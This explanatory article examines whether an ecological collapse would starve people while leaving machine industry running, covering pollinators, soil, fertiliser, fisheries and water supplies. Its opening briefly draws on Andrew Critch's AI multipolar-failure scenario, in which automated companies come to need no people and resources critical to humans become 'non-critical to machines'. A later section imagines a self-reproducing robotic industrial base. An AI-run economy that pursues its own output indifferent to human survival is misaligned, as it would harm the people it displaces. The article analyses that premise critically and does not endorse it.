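# Dependence of human survival and of machine industry on a functioning biosphere

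## Two kinds of dependence on living things

People depend on other living things for nearly everything they eat and, in part, for clean water. Mines, power plants and chip factories use far less from farms and forests, though they too need water, a workable climate and human staff. If the living world failed badly enough, people and machines might fare very differently. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on the risks of AI, gave arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen as examples of resources "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines".

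The phrase comes at the end of a story, told in several versions, about companies that automate until they need no people. Critch's subject was competition between companies. He offered the phrase almost as an aside and did not argue that machines can do without the three resources.

His contrast combines the claim that an ecological collapse would starve people with the claim that industry would survive it. Either could be false while the other is true. If people could make enough food in tanks, a collapse would not necessarily starve them, whatever it did to industry. If chip plants turned out to need something that only living systems provide, people would starve and industry would fail too.

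### What living systems supply

The biosphere is all living things on Earth together with the soils, waters and air that they shape. An ecosystem is a part of the biosphere, such as a forest or a reef, in which organisms interact with one another and with their surroundings. An ecosystem service is something living systems do that people or industry use, such as pollinating a crop or slowing the runoff from a hillside. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) defines the term to cover only benefits to people, including recreation and a sense of place, neither of which machine industry needs.

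Official statistics divide what the economy takes from nature into categories that don't help much here. The United Nations framework for environmental accounts, as *Flows from Environment to Economy* describes it for the oceans, separates ecosystem services from natural resource inputs, which are the physical materials that people extract. Harvested fish and seabed minerals both count as natural resource inputs. This grouping may be sensible for accounting, but a collapse of the biosphere would eliminate the fish and leave the minerals in place.

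A more useful division goes by what happens to the supply when present life fails.

A **biological input** is a material or service that a process takes from organisms that are alive or recently were. For example, people eat bread and fish, and tyre factories buy natural rubber, which workers tap from trees. Once the organisms die, nothing replenishes the supply.

A **fossil stock** is coal, oil, gas or limestone that past life produced, and it would remain available if present life failed. Steelworks use coke, made from coal, to remove the oxygen from iron ore. Food production also draws on fossil stocks, because most manufacturers make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas or coal. Farmers used 185 million tonnes of nutrients in inorganic fertiliser in 2022, of which 58% was nitrogen (Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations [FAO], 2024).

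A **regulated condition** is a physical condition, such as river flow or temperature, that living systems influence but do not supply as a material. For example, a town may rely on a river that an upstream forest keeps steady through the dry months. Chip factories also need reliable water. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) lists a drought in Taiwan among the causes of the worldwide chip shortage during the COVID pandemic. This is good evidence that chipmaking depends on water. It is not evidence of how much of that water depends on living things, because the paper does not trace the drought to any loss of them, and rain can fail even where no forest has been lost.

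Critch's three examples involve different kinds of dependence. Arable land yields biological inputs, while the supply of drinking water is largely a regulated condition. Oxygen comes from photosynthesis, but so much has built up in the air that it is more like an accumulated stock than a regular harvest. It is also not obvious that all three are "non-critical to machines", since chip plants use a good deal of water, and every furnace or engine that burns fuel in air uses oxygen. Whether a given machine could manage without water or oxygen has to be settled case by case.

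### Three tests

When a process uses something from the biosphere, how much trouble losing it would cause depends on three further factors.

An input is essential if output falls to zero without it, however small its share of cost. A chip plant can run without the lawn in front of it but not without clean water.

Replacing a living thing reduces dependence only if the replacement does not depend on the same living systems. Synthetic rubber made from oil would qualify, since oil is a fossil stock. Renting honeybees to pollinate an orchard in place of wild bees may save the orchard, but it would still depend on bees.

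A buffer is the time a stock lasts after its supply stops, which equals the stock divided by its rate of use. A warehouse that holds 90 tonnes and ships 3 tonnes a day has a buffer of 30 days, or 60 if its managers halve the shipments.

Buffers vary enormously. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that atmospheric oxygen would last hundreds of thousands of years if all oxygen production stopped, and that half of the Earth's soil has a lifespan of 1,000 years or more. A soil's lifespan is the time erosion would take to remove it. Harvests need much more than soil and could fail while the soil remains, so the buffer that matters for feeding people is stored food.

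The last two tests have to be applied together, because a replacement that takes three years to build is no help when the buffer lasts three months. Elliott and Jackson make the same point about ordinary supply chains: firms soon exhaust their inventories, and new sources of production can take months or years to appear. Two studies they cite fit this pattern. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) used quarterly data and found that inputs were complements, so a shortage of one made the others less useful. Carvalho and colleagues (2021) followed firms for a year after the Great East Japan Earthquake and found that inputs were weak substitutes. Given time, firms find ways around a shortage, so an answer to "what could replace it?" must include how long the replacement would take.

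### Why a small share of cost proves little

Farming's small share of world GDP does not show that the rest of the economy could absorb the loss of farming. By FAO's figures, farming produced $3.8 trillion of value in 2022, about 4% of a world GDP of $89.5 trillion. It employs 26% of the world's workers.

Some very good economists have reasoned in roughly this way. Herman Daly's *When Smart People Make Dumb Mistakes* (2000) collects three examples, all about climate change. William Nordhaus told *Science* in 1991 that farming was just 3% of US output, so the effect on the US economy could not be very large. Wilfred Beckerman wrote in 1995 that even a 50% fall in farm output would cut national product by only 1.5%. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1997 that a drastic fall in farm productivity would raise the cost of living by one or two percent.

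To see what goes wrong, take an economy that uses two inputs in fixed proportions:

output = min(a, b)

Here *a* is food, *b* is everything else, and each unit of output needs one unit of both, so output is min(*a*, *b*), the smaller of the two numbers. If *a* and *b* both start at 100, output is 100. If a unit of food costs $4 and a unit of everything else costs $96, food is 4% of total cost. If the harvest then halves, output falls to min(50, 100) = 50. The economy loses half its output, and half of everything else stands idle. Beckerman's method would put the loss at 4% of 50%, or 2%. If the harvest fails entirely, output is zero. The $4 price doesn't affect these output figures because the formula contains no prices.

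Why would anyone expect the cost share to work? There is a respectable theorem behind it, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the derivation. A firm that minimises its costs buys inputs in such amounts that the price of each is proportional to the extra output that one more unit would bring. Suppose also that doubling all the inputs doubles output. It then follows that

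cost share of *a* = (∂Y/∂a) × (a/Y)

where Y is output. The right-hand side is the elasticity of output with respect to *a*, that is, the percentage change in output when *a* changes by 1%. So if food has a 4% share, losing 1% of the food lowers output by 0.04%.

This describes the slope at one point, so it holds only for small changes near that point and does not justify multiplying 4% by a half. With fixed proportions, it fails even for small changes. The function has a corner where *a* equals *b*. An extra unit of food there adds nothing to output, while losing a unit reduces output by a whole unit. The elasticity is therefore zero for an increase in food and one for a decrease, not 4% in either case.

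Daly objected that the price of food reflects what one more unit is worth to people who already have plenty, and that people do not cut back much on food when it gets expensive. In a famine, he argued, the price would soar, and farming's share of national product could easily rise from 3% to 90%. He added that the foundation of a building may be only 3% of its height, but adding 3% at the top would not make up for removing it. He accepted that the economists' argument works if climate change has only a marginal effect on harvests, but we cannot assume that in a collapse.

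Elliott and Jackson show how large the gap can be in an ordinary industrial shock. The market for integrated circuits is about $500 billion a year. If their makers become 5% less productive, the long-run cost, after everyone has adjusted, is about $25 billion. In the short run, a 5% shortage of circuits holds up 5% of the final goods that contain them. Together, the goods that contain circuits are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is about $250 billion, ten times as much. Elliott and Jackson also quote Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, who in 2013 imagined economists explaining that electricity is only 4% of the economy, so losing 80% of it could not shrink the economy by more than about 3%. Farming is also about 4% of the world economy.

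The long-run figure is less reassuring for food than for chips. It applies when an input becomes somewhat more expensive to make, not when nobody can make it at all. People who have run out of food would also starve before any long-run adjustment could help them.

Still, min(a, b) overstates the harm from small losses, because the world starts with more food than it needs. If *a* is 120 and *b* is 100, the first 20 units of food can be lost without reducing output. Some of the surplus is food that rich countries waste, or the large amount of grain they feed to animals. But the formula applies to each person separately, because one person's surplus feeds another only if somebody moves it. FAO estimates that about 733 million people were undernourished in 2023, when more than a quarter of adults in the Americas, Europe and Oceania were obese.

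The same fallacy could mislead us about machines. A mining company may spend a tiny part of its budget on rubber, wood and other biological inputs, but the size of that spending doesn't show whether it could dig without them. Some small purchases are essential, though many are dispensable. Similarly, the UK government put the value of ecosystem services to Britain in 2022 at £87 billion, or 3% of GDP, but this figure doesn't show what would happen if the services stopped.

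### Three grades of collapse

"Ecological collapse" can mean anything from the loss of a reef to a dead planet. The UK government uses "ecosystem collapse" to mean that a single ecosystem has passed a threshold and can no longer maintain its essential structure or function. The change may be irreversible. The Amazon basin turning into drier savannah would be an example. That would be a disaster for many people and species, but savannah is still a living ecosystem, and crops would still grow on other continents.

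For the two claims in Critch's contrast, what matters is how much of the world's living production stops. Three grades are enough:

- **Partial collapse** is the loss of most wild pollinators and fisheries while staple crops still grow.
- **Agricultural collapse** is the failure of most crops and pasture worldwide for years.
- **Near-total collapse** is the death of most plants and plankton.

These are definitions and carry no view on how likely each grade is.

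The three grades of collapse differ in what they remove, as well as in how many people they would threaten. Partial collapse removes some biological inputs but leaves most of the tonnage of food. Agricultural collapse removes the main food supply but need not kill the forests, so timber and steady river flow might remain. Near-total collapse ends the supply of every biological input once stores run out, and the regulated conditions begin to drift as well. Fossil stocks stay in the ground in all three. A claim that industry would survive "ecological collapse" therefore needs to specify the grade, because surviving the loss of wild bees is a much weaker claim than surviving the loss of plants.

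### Industry with people and without them

It also matters which industry we have in mind. Today people run the mines, power plants and factories, even the highly automated ones, and people eat. In the terms of the formula above,

industrial output = min(machines, workers)

and the number of workers cannot exceed the number whom the food supply can feed. Food thus becomes an essential input to steel and microchips, although no steelworks lists wheat among its raw materials. For this kind of industry the two claims pull against each other. If an agricultural collapse starved nearly everyone, it would stop the factories too, whether or not they could manage without rubber.

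Critch's contrast makes more sense for a robotic industrial base, meaning mines, power plants, factories and transport that run, repair and reproduce themselves without human labour. No such base exists. Even a warehouse full of robots depends on people to make the spare parts, mine the copper for the motors and mend the power lines. A robotic base would not need food for workers, and its remaining links to the biosphere would be biological materials, water and climate.

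The order of events also matters. If agriculture collapsed before anyone had built a robotic industrial base, the collapse would damage an industry that still needed its workers, and would probably take away the means of building that base.

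## How pollinators, soils and fisheries feed people

How badly an ecological collapse would hurt people depends on which foods it took away. People need large amounts of calories and protein, and tiny amounts of vitamins and minerals, known as micronutrients. Without enough calories a child starves, but a child who eats plenty of rice and little else can still go blind from a lack of vitamin A. Insects, soils and fish contribute very different things to the diet, and losing bees, the most publicized loss, would remove surprisingly few calories.

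### Why wheat does not need bees

Most crops that people grow for their seeds or fruit produce them only after pollen reaches the female part of a flower. Wind carries maize pollen, while wheat and rice flowers mostly pollinate themselves. An apple tree usually needs pollen from another variety, and insects have to bring it because wind carries apple pollen poorly.

In *Importance of pollinators in changing landscapes for world crops*, Klein, Vaissière and colleagues (2006) used production data from 200 countries to determine which food crops benefit from animal pollination. Of the 57 biggest single crops, 18 do not benefit. Cereals and sugarcane dominate this group, which makes up 60% of world production by weight.

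Potatoes, sweet potatoes and manioc (also called cassava) would survive the loss of pollinating insects. Farmers grow them from pieces of tuber or stem, and people eat the tuber or root, so the harvest doesn't depend on flowers setting seed. Plant breeders do need seeds to create new varieties, so without insects they would have a harder time replacing a variety that had lost its resistance to a disease.

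Many fruits and nuts depend much more on animal pollinators. For 13 crops, including cocoa, vanilla, Brazil nuts, kiwi fruit, watermelons and pumpkins, production falls by 90% or more when experimenters keep animals away from the flowers. Another 30 crops lose between 40% and 90%, 27 lose between 10% and 40%, and 21 lose less than 10%. Seven crops showed no loss, including chickpeas, peas and lentils, which are sources of protein.

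These classes come mostly from experiments on single flowers, clusters of flowers or whole plants. The results may not carry over exactly to an orchard, since a plant that sets fewer fruits can put more resources into each one. Varieties of the same crop, such as almonds or citrus, also differ a good deal.

### From 35% of output to 3–8%

Klein and colleagues calculated that crops that benefit from pollinators provide 35% of the world's food by weight. This figure includes the whole output of any crop that benefits at all, so much less food would be lost if pollinators disappeared. In *How much does agriculture depend on pollinators?*, Aizen, Garibaldi and colleagues (2009) estimated that total farm output would fall by 3% to 8%.

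The 35% is about 2.3 billion tonnes of food a year. Roughly 36% of that weight comes from potatoes, manioc and other crops for which insect pollination matters only in breeding. A further 9% comes from crops grown for their leaves, stems or roots, from seeds that insects help to produce. The remaining 55%, or about 19% of world food production, comes from crops whose fruits or seeds people eat.

Most of these crops would lose only part of their yield. Suppose that a crop's dependence, D, is the fraction of output that disappears without pollinators. An orchard that grows 100 tonnes with D = 0.25 would still grow 75 tonnes. All 100 tonnes count towards the 35%, but only 25 are at risk. If D averaged 0.25 across the 19% of production, the total loss would be

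0.25 × 19% ≈ 5%

which is inside the range of 3% to 8%. The ends of the range correspond to average dependences of about 0.16 and 0.42. This is only a check that the two figures are compatible, since Aizen and colleagues used a different list of 87 crops and data from 1961 to 2006. NERC (2022), the UK's Natural Environment Research Council, gives a similar picture for what countries consume. About 18% of the average country's crop consumption comes from animal-pollinated crops, and 3% to 8% of consumption arises directly from pollination.

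Replacing the lost food crop by crop would require expanding farmland by much more than 3% to 8%. A crop that loses a fraction D of its yield needs 1/(1 − D) times as much land to produce the same harvest. A crop that loses 25% of its yield therefore needs a third more land, and one that loses 90% needs ten times as much. Aizen and colleagues estimated that the percentage increase in land would be several times the percentage loss of output, with the biggest increases in developing countries. Farmers could replace the lost tonnage on far less land by planting cereals, but cereals would not replace the lost vitamins.

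The range of 3% to 8% might be too low. It dates from 2009, and more recent data suggest that many crops depend more heavily on pollinators than previously thought. *Pollinator declines, international trade and global food security* (Feuerbacher, 2025) compares the older figures with those in a 2024 review by Siopa and colleagues. Estimated dependence rose from 5% to 91% for papayas, from 5% to 80% for lemons and from 5% to 81% for oil palms. Oil palm matters most for calories because it is a major source of cooking oil. According to the UK government, nearly half of packaged products contain imported palm oil.

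On the other hand, most estimates assume the loss of every pollinator, including honeybees kept in hives. Partial collapse, as defined earlier, removes most *wild* pollinators. *Ecosystem services and agriculture*, a 2010 review, reports that over 40% of the most important animal-pollinated crops depend on wild pollinators, often in addition to honeybees. Beekeepers could make up some of the loss by moving hives, although honeybees are poor substitutes for wild insects on some crops and have serious pests and diseases.

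In *The economic, agricultural, and food security repercussions of a wild pollinator collapse*, Feuerbacher, Kempen and colleagues (2025) modelled wild insects separately from managed ones and simulated the loss of all wild pollinators in Europe by 2030. In the simulation, European crop yields fell by 7.8%. Output of crops that depend on pollinators fell by 15.5% and their prices rose by 18.6%, while output of other crops hardly changed. World crop production fell by 0.3%.

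The world figure is so small partly because Europe grows only about 10% of the world's pollination-dependent crops by value, and partly because farmers elsewhere planted more. Europe imported more fruit and vegetables, many of them from Asia and Latin America. If wild pollinators collapsed on every continent at once, there would be no unaffected farmers to import from. The European result therefore shows how well trade can absorb a regional loss, which is much easier to absorb than a global one.

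### What would be missing from the diet

The foods at risk are mostly fruits, nuts and vegetables, so weight is a poor measure of the nutrients people would lose. *Contribution of Pollinator-Mediated Crops to Nutrients in the Human Food Supply* (Eilers, Kremen and colleagues, 2011) repeated the calculation for nutrients. It multiplied the average output of more than 150 crops between 1997 and 2007 by each crop's nutrient content, and applied the dependence figures from Klein and colleagues.

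Animal pollination accounted directly for 2.6% of the energy and 3% of the protein in these crops. The shares were larger for some micronutrients: 41% of vitamin A, 20% of vitamin C, 9% of calcium, 7% of folate (a B vitamin that pregnant women need to prevent certain birth defects) and 6% of iron. The calculation left out sugar crops and animal products, so these are shares of the nutrients in the counted crops, not in everything people eat.

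Without pollinators, the crops that benefit from them would still provide about four-fifths of their vitamin C. These crops contain more than 90% of the vitamin C in all crops, so quoting that figure alone would exaggerate the loss.

#### Estimates of deaths

Smith, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of decreases of animal pollinators on human nutrition and global health*, estimated how many people would die from the loss of nutrients as pollinators decline. They started with estimates of the supply of 224 foods in 156 countries and reduced each crop according to its dependence on pollinators. In their model, world supplies of fruit fell by 23%, nuts and seeds by 22%, and vegetables by 16%. They then combined these losses with data on how diet affects the risk of disease.

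Losing all pollination would cause 1.42 million extra deaths a year, raising deaths worldwide by 2.7%. Nearly all of the harm would come from heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancers associated with eating too little fruit, vegetables and nuts. Losing half of all pollination would cause about 700,000 extra deaths a year.

None of these people would die of hunger, because the researchers ruled out famine by assuming that everyone would replace the lost calories with cereals, roots and tubers. That assumption is reasonable for the world as a whole, since a small increase in staples would replace 2.6% of the energy in crops, but it is less reasonable for families that sell fruit to buy their rice.

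The researchers also assumed that nobody would adapt, for example by pollinating crops by hand, taking vitamin supplements or switching to a different fruit. That probably makes the estimated death toll too high. The estimate would also be too high if people who eat more fruit tend to be healthier for other reasons, since the disease risks come largely from comparing people with different diets. The published uncertainty interval, 1.38 to 1.48 million, is very narrow because it does not include uncertainties like these.

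In *Pollinator Deficits, Food Consumption, and Consequences for Human Health*, Smith, Mueller and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people already die because crops have too few pollinators. For 63 crops that benefit from pollinators, they compared actual yields with those of the best farms in a similar climate. Measurements from 344 fields in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe suggested that a shortage of pollinators causes about a quarter of the difference. They then used an economic model to estimate who would have eaten the food lost to this shortage.

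Having too few pollinators currently causes an estimated loss of 3% to 5% of fruit, vegetable and nut production, and 427,000 excess deaths a year. The uncertainty interval for deaths is wide, from 86,000 to 691,000, mainly because little is known about how much of a yield gap pollinators explain. Poor countries lose the most food, but middle-income and rich countries have the most deaths because they have more heart disease and other chronic illness. The 427,000 deaths are separate from the 1.42 million estimated to occur if today's pollinators disappeared.

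Klein and colleagues' classification of how much each crop depends on pollinators did not help to predict measured yields in the 344 fields, which Smith and colleagues called surprising. Few working farms may ever be as short of insects as a flower inside a net, in which case the measurements did not cover the extreme case. Still, the result is a reason to doubt precise forecasts of what a total loss of pollinators would do.

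#### What happens when prices rise

If pollinators collapsed, fruit would become scarce and expensive, and farmers would plant more of it. Feuerbacher modelled these responses for about 120 crops and 22 world regions. In the model run with the newer dependence data, a complete loss of pollinators raised crop prices by 30%, cut the supply of vitamin A from crops by 8%, and caused an overall loss of $729 billion, or 0.9% of world GDP.

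The equations for a single crop are simple. Let *P* be its price, *B* the fixed amount that consumers spend on it, and *a* a constant that sets how costly it is to grow. Then

supply = (P/a) × (1 − D)

demand = B/P

Setting supply equal to demand gives P = √(aB/(1 − D)). Losing the pollinators therefore multiplies the price by 1/√(1 − D) and the quantity by √(1 − D). For a crop with D = 0.75, the price doubles and output halves. Without the extra planting, output would fall by three-quarters.

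The formula's results also depend heavily on the biological data. Papaya output falls by about 2.5% if the crop's dependence is 5%, but by 70% if it is 91%.

The direction of the effect on vitamin A is clear enough, but estimates of its size differ by a factor of five, from an 8% fall to the 41% that Eilers and colleagues attributed to pollination. Higher prices and extra planting cannot explain the whole difference, because by the square-root formula a 41% physical loss would still become a fall of at least 23%. The rest must come from other choices of method, such as which crops are included and how much vitamin A is assigned to each.

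Uwingabire and Gallai's 2024 claim that prices would rise by 187% deserves less weight, because Feuerbacher found serious errors when he rebuilt their model. For instance, their equations split everyone's food budget equally among all crops, so a household would spend as much on papayas as on rice.

#### Ten villages in Nepal

World averages hide large differences between people. The best measurements of a single population come from a remote district of Nepal. *Pollinators support the nutrition and income of vulnerable communities* (Timberlake, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) draws on a year of diet records from 776 people in ten farming villages. The researchers also recorded which insects visited the villagers' crops and examined the pollen on their bodies, so they could trace nutrients in a meal back to particular insect species.

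Crops that benefit from pollinators made up 18% of the villagers' diet by weight but supplied 67% of its vitamin A and 68% of its folate. In simulations, losing all local pollinators cut the villagers' intake of vitamin A by 21%, folate by 19%, and vitamin C and calcium by 14% each. Even without this loss, about half of the young children were stunted (too short for their age), and the average chance that a villager was getting enough vitamin A was 3%.

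The villagers got their energy, protein and fat largely from rice and vegetable oil that traders brought in, so their calories did not depend much on local bees. But the simulated loss of pollinators cut their farm income by 44% on average, mostly through apples and beans, and the effect varied greatly between households.

A loss of pollinators could leave people hungry, probably most directly by reducing their income. A different ecological shock, the fungal disease leaf rust, had a similar effect on income when it left many Central American coffee growers with no crop at all between 2012 and 2014. The growers relied on coffee for money, not food, and some estimates put the number of people displaced by the disease at 373,000, according to the UK government.

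An earlier study, *Do Pollinators Contribute to Nutritional Health?* (Ellis, Myers and Ricketts, 2015), covered five nutrients in four developing countries. It found that without pollinators, between 0% and 56% of people would become at risk of a deficiency, depending on the place and the nutrient.

Part of this variation comes from how researchers count. People count as "newly" deficient only if they had slightly more than enough before. Smith and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a total loss of pollinators would make only 0.2% of people in Southeast Asia newly deficient in vitamin A, but 96% of people there were already below the requirement and would get even less.

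Eilers and colleagues doubted that pills or fortified flour could replace the missing vitamins. They argued that adding vitamins to flour requires an organised food industry, that many poor people have no access to supplements, and that fruit may contain useful substances nobody has identified. They also suggested that supplements may themselves come from plants that need pollinators. This may be true of herbal remedies, but factories can make vitamin A from petrochemicals. The obstacles are mostly money and distribution, so the lost vitamins would be easier to replace than lost staple crops.

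### What soil does, and what fertiliser replaces

Every staple crop needs something for its roots to grow in, and for almost all of the world's food that is soil. Soil contains ground-up rock, dead plant matter, water, air and a vast number of living things. It supplies crops with nutrients, stores water between rains, and has a structure that roots can push through and breathe in.

Bacteria and fungi release nutrients as they feed on dead roots, straw and manure. Plants cannot use nitrogen gas from the air, but some bacteria convert it into ammonia, which plants can use. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* notes that about 20,000 plant species host such bacteria, and that many other bacteria of this kind live freely in the soil. Extinctions are therefore unlikely to stop this conversion altogether.

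Natural processes supply nitrogen far too slowly for today's harvests. Every tonne of wheat harvested removes nutrients from the field, which farmers replace with fertiliser. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, which comes mostly from fossil fuels. By common estimates, around half the people alive depend on food that could not be grown without this fertiliser.

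FAO's figures for 2022, given earlier, imply that farmers used about 107 million tonnes of nitrogen in inorganic fertiliser, or 13 kilograms for each person on Earth. Protein is about 16% nitrogen, so someone who eats 60 grams of protein a day takes in about 3.5 kilograms of nitrogen a year. Farmers therefore apply nearly four times as much nitrogen as people need to eat. Rain washes some of the fertiliser nitrogen out of the fields, some escapes into the air, and livestock excrete most of the nitrogen in their feed.

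People could cut a lot of waste if fertiliser became scarce. They could eat more grain directly and feed less of it to animals, and farmers could plant more beans and return more manure to the fields. These changes are very unlikely to make up for a sudden and complete loss of fertiliser. Soils hold some nitrogen in reserve, so harvests would not drop to zero in the first year, but they would fall well below what eight billion people need.

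This dependence is more on industry than on the living world. In this case, food production relies on factories, whose workers also need food. An ecological collapse that left the soil intact but disrupted gas supplies, chemical plants or shipping could still cause a famine.

Phosphorus, another nutrient in fertiliser, comes from mined rock. The same forum post puts the supply at about 1,000 years and says that mining and processing waste about 30% of the material. Even with a large stock underground, countries that have to import phosphorus are vulnerable. The UK government says that China and Morocco dominate production, and that Britain relies partly on imports for both nitrogen and phosphorus.

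Crops also need soil to supply them with water and air, which fertiliser cannot do. Roots, worms and threads of fungus bind soil into crumbs, and the gaps between the crumbs let rain soak in and air reach the roots. Decayed plant matter helps the soil hold enough water for a crop to survive two dry weeks. When soil loses this structure, rain runs off the surface, and a crop may fail for lack of water even if it is well fertilised.

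The forum post takes a more relaxed view, claiming that "Topsoil is not necessary for modern agriculture" and that farmers could use fertiliser, irrigation and lime on depleted soil indefinitely. Fertiliser does replace nutrients, and lime does correct acidity. Irrigation can also replace the water that healthy soil would have stored, but only where there is water to pump. None of these rebuilds the soil's structure. Remedies such as cover crops, manure and leaving straw on the field do, but they work through living plants and soil organisms. Careful farmers can probably keep their soil with these remedies, but they would not be available in a near-total collapse.

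### Are there 60 harvests left?

A popular claim holds that erosion and other damage have left the world's soils with only 60 harvests, or about 60 years of farming. Erosion is the removal of soil by wind and water, and it is a serious problem wherever soil disappears faster than it forms. The time until the soil is gone is

lifespan = depth ÷ (erosion rate − formation rate)

Soil 30 centimetres deep would disappear in 60 years if erosion exceeded formation by 5 millimetres a year. At a net loss of 0.3 millimetres a year, about a seventeenth of that rate, it would last 1,000 years.

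If the forum post is roughly right that half the world's soil will last 1,000 years or more, the claim of 60 harvests cannot be true of the world as a whole, though it might well be true of particular fields. The 1,000-year figure does not cover the other half, some of which is thin soil on steep slopes. Deep soil on another continent would not help a country whose farmers work such land.

The formula also shows why better farming can help so much. If a field has 30 centimetres of soil, loses 1 millimetre a year and gains 0.1, the soil will last about 330 years. If the farmer plants cover crops and stops ploughing, and erosion falls by 80% to 0.2 millimetres a year, the soil will last 3,000 years, nine times as long. If erosion falls to the rate of formation, the soil will not run out.

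Yields can start to fall long before the soil is gone, because thinner soil holds less water and gives roots less room. But the decline would be gradual and would vary from place to place.

Changes in the weather could cause a much faster loss of farmland. The UK government thinks it highly likely that the severe degradation or collapse of critical ecosystems, such as the Amazon and Congo rainforests, would severely cut crop yields and reduce the world's arable land. "Highly likely" here means a probability of about 80% to 90% that these effects would follow if the ecosystems collapsed, and the estimate comes from a document that deliberately considers a reasonable worst case. The losses would come mainly from changes in rainfall and climate, which can ruin a harvest even where the soil is intact.

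### How much of the diet comes from fish

Fish and other aquatic foods provide only about 6% of the protein that people eat and 15% of the animal protein, but some populations rely on fish heavily. According to the FAO, people caught about 91 million tonnes of wild fish, shellfish and other aquatic animals in 2022 and farmed about 94 million tonnes. It was the first year in which farms produced more than people caught.

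Wild fisheries supply a tiny share of the calories people need. If people ate the entire wild catch, 60% of its weight was edible, and each edible kilogram held 1,200 calories, it would provide each of eight billion people with about 22 calories a day, roughly 1% of an adult's needs. The true figure is lower because fishers sell part of the catch for animal feed. Replacing these calories would take only a little more grain.

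As with pollinators, averages understate how much some people depend on aquatic foods. About 3.2 billion people get at least a fifth of their animal protein from them. In Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ghana, Indonesia, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and some small island states, the share is around half or more. Many of these people are poor, live near a coast, lake or river, and could not easily buy meat or eggs instead.

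For people who depend on fish, protein may be easier to replace than micronutrients. Beans and lentils can provide protein, and some of the main pulses don't need insect pollination. Fish also supply iodine, zinc, iron and vitamin B12, which plants lack. People who eat small fish whole get calcium from the bones. Oily fish contain omega-3 fats, which are scarce in most other foods. A diet of rice and a little fish may be barely adequate, so losing the fish would make it inadequate.

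Fish farms would partly make up for the loss of wild fish, but they still depend in part on wild species. Farmers raise carp largely on plants and crop-based feed, so carp farming could continue as long as staple crops grew. Mussels and oysters feed by filtering plankton from the water and would suffer if the plankton died. Salmon and shrimp farmers still buy feed that contains wild-caught fish, although they now use more soya and other crops. If marine life collapsed and farming on land survived, people would probably eat more carp and much less salmon.

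### Which losses cause famine

Losing every pollinator and every wild fishery together would remove about 4% of the world's calories on the estimates above, or more if the newer figures for oil palm are right. Grain now fed to animals could cover that loss if it reached the people who needed it. Partial collapse would therefore mean worse diets, more disease and severe local hunger, especially among people who lost their income. A global famine would occur only if staple crops failed, or the supply of fertiliser they depend on.

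The table compares these losses. The figures for fish assume that wild catches supply about half of all aquatic food, and the last two rows are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What is lost | Calories at risk | Protein at risk | Micronutrients at risk | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All animal pollinators | 2.6% of the energy in crops (Eilers and colleagues) | 3% of the protein in crops | In crops: vitamin A 41%, vitamin C 20%, calcium 9%, folate 7%, iron 6%. After markets adjust, vitamin A 8% (Feuerbacher) | Malnutrition and chronic disease |
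| All wild fisheries | About 1% of needs | About 3% of all protein and 7% of animal protein, but far more in some countries | Vitamin B12, iodine, zinc, iron and calcium, mainly among people who eat little other animal food | Malnutrition, severe in places that rely on fish |
| Soil, through erosion at today's pace | Little in any one year, but whole harvests on the thinnest soils over decades | As for calories | As for calories | Local hunger and a slow decline |
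| All synthetic nitrogen fertiliser | Up to about half, over several seasons | Up to about half | Large losses as harvests shrink | Famine |
| Most crops and pasture worldwide (agricultural collapse) | Most of the supply | Most of the supply | Most of the supply | Famine once stored food runs out |

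## Clean water and breathable air

In an ecological collapse, famine would almost certainly come before thirst or suffocation, even though people die within days without water and within minutes without oxygen. Water treatment can replace most of the natural processes that clean drinking water, and the air holds so much oxygen that the death of every plant would barely change the amount within a lifetime.

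### How land cleans water

Rain that falls on a forest drips onto a layer of dead leaves, soaks into the ground and may take weeks or months to reach a stream. Tree roots also hold the soil on slopes. On bare ground, much of the rain runs straight off, carrying soil and dung.

As water seeps through soil, the pores strain out particles, and clay binds some metals and chemicals. Microbes feed on dissolved waste and break it down into carbon dioxide, water and simple salts. Many germs from human and animal guts die on the way because the soil is cold and other microbes eat them.

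Wetlands slow water enough for mud to settle out. Bacteria in the airless mud turn nitrate, a pollutant from fertiliser and sewage, into harmless nitrogen gas.

A water treatment plant does these jobs faster and in far less space. Operators add alum, an aluminium salt that makes fine particles clump together and sink. They run the water through sand to catch what is left, and kill the remaining germs with chlorine or ultraviolet light. Most treatment plants rely on chemical and physical processes because biological ones are slower and harder to control, according to *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*. Many sewage works are an exception and grow bacteria in tanks to eat the waste, but those bacteria arrive with the sewage and don't need a forest.

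### New York's unfiltered water

New York City relies on the land around its reservoirs to keep its water clean. The National Academies' *Review of the New York City Watershed Protection Program* (2020) describes a system that supplies about a billion gallons (3.8 billion litres) a day to 9.5 million people. About 90% of the water comes from the Catskill and Delaware watersheds, the mountain land that drains into the city's more distant reservoirs. Forest covers 72% to 93% of the land around each of the six main reservoirs in these watersheds. The city disinfects this water with chlorine and ultraviolet light but does not filter it.

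Federal rules from 1989 require cities to filter water from rivers and lakes unless they can show that the source is clean enough. New York City won its first waiver in 1993. *The Future of Filtration Avoidance* (NYC DEP, 2026) reports that about $2.9 billion has been spent or committed since the mid-1990s to protect the source. The city has bought land, paid farmers to keep manure out of streams, upgraded sewage works and repaired more than 7,100 septic systems.

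Estimates of the cost of a filtration plant for New York City have risen. Before a federal review in 2001, the New York City Independent Budget Office estimated $2.74 billion to $6 billion, plus at least $100 million a year to run it. Kenny (2006), in *Ecosystem Services in the New York City Watershed*, used $6 billion plus $250 million a year. Circle of Blue's *After more than two decades landmark New York City watershed protection plan* gives up to $10 billion, plus several hundred million dollars a year.

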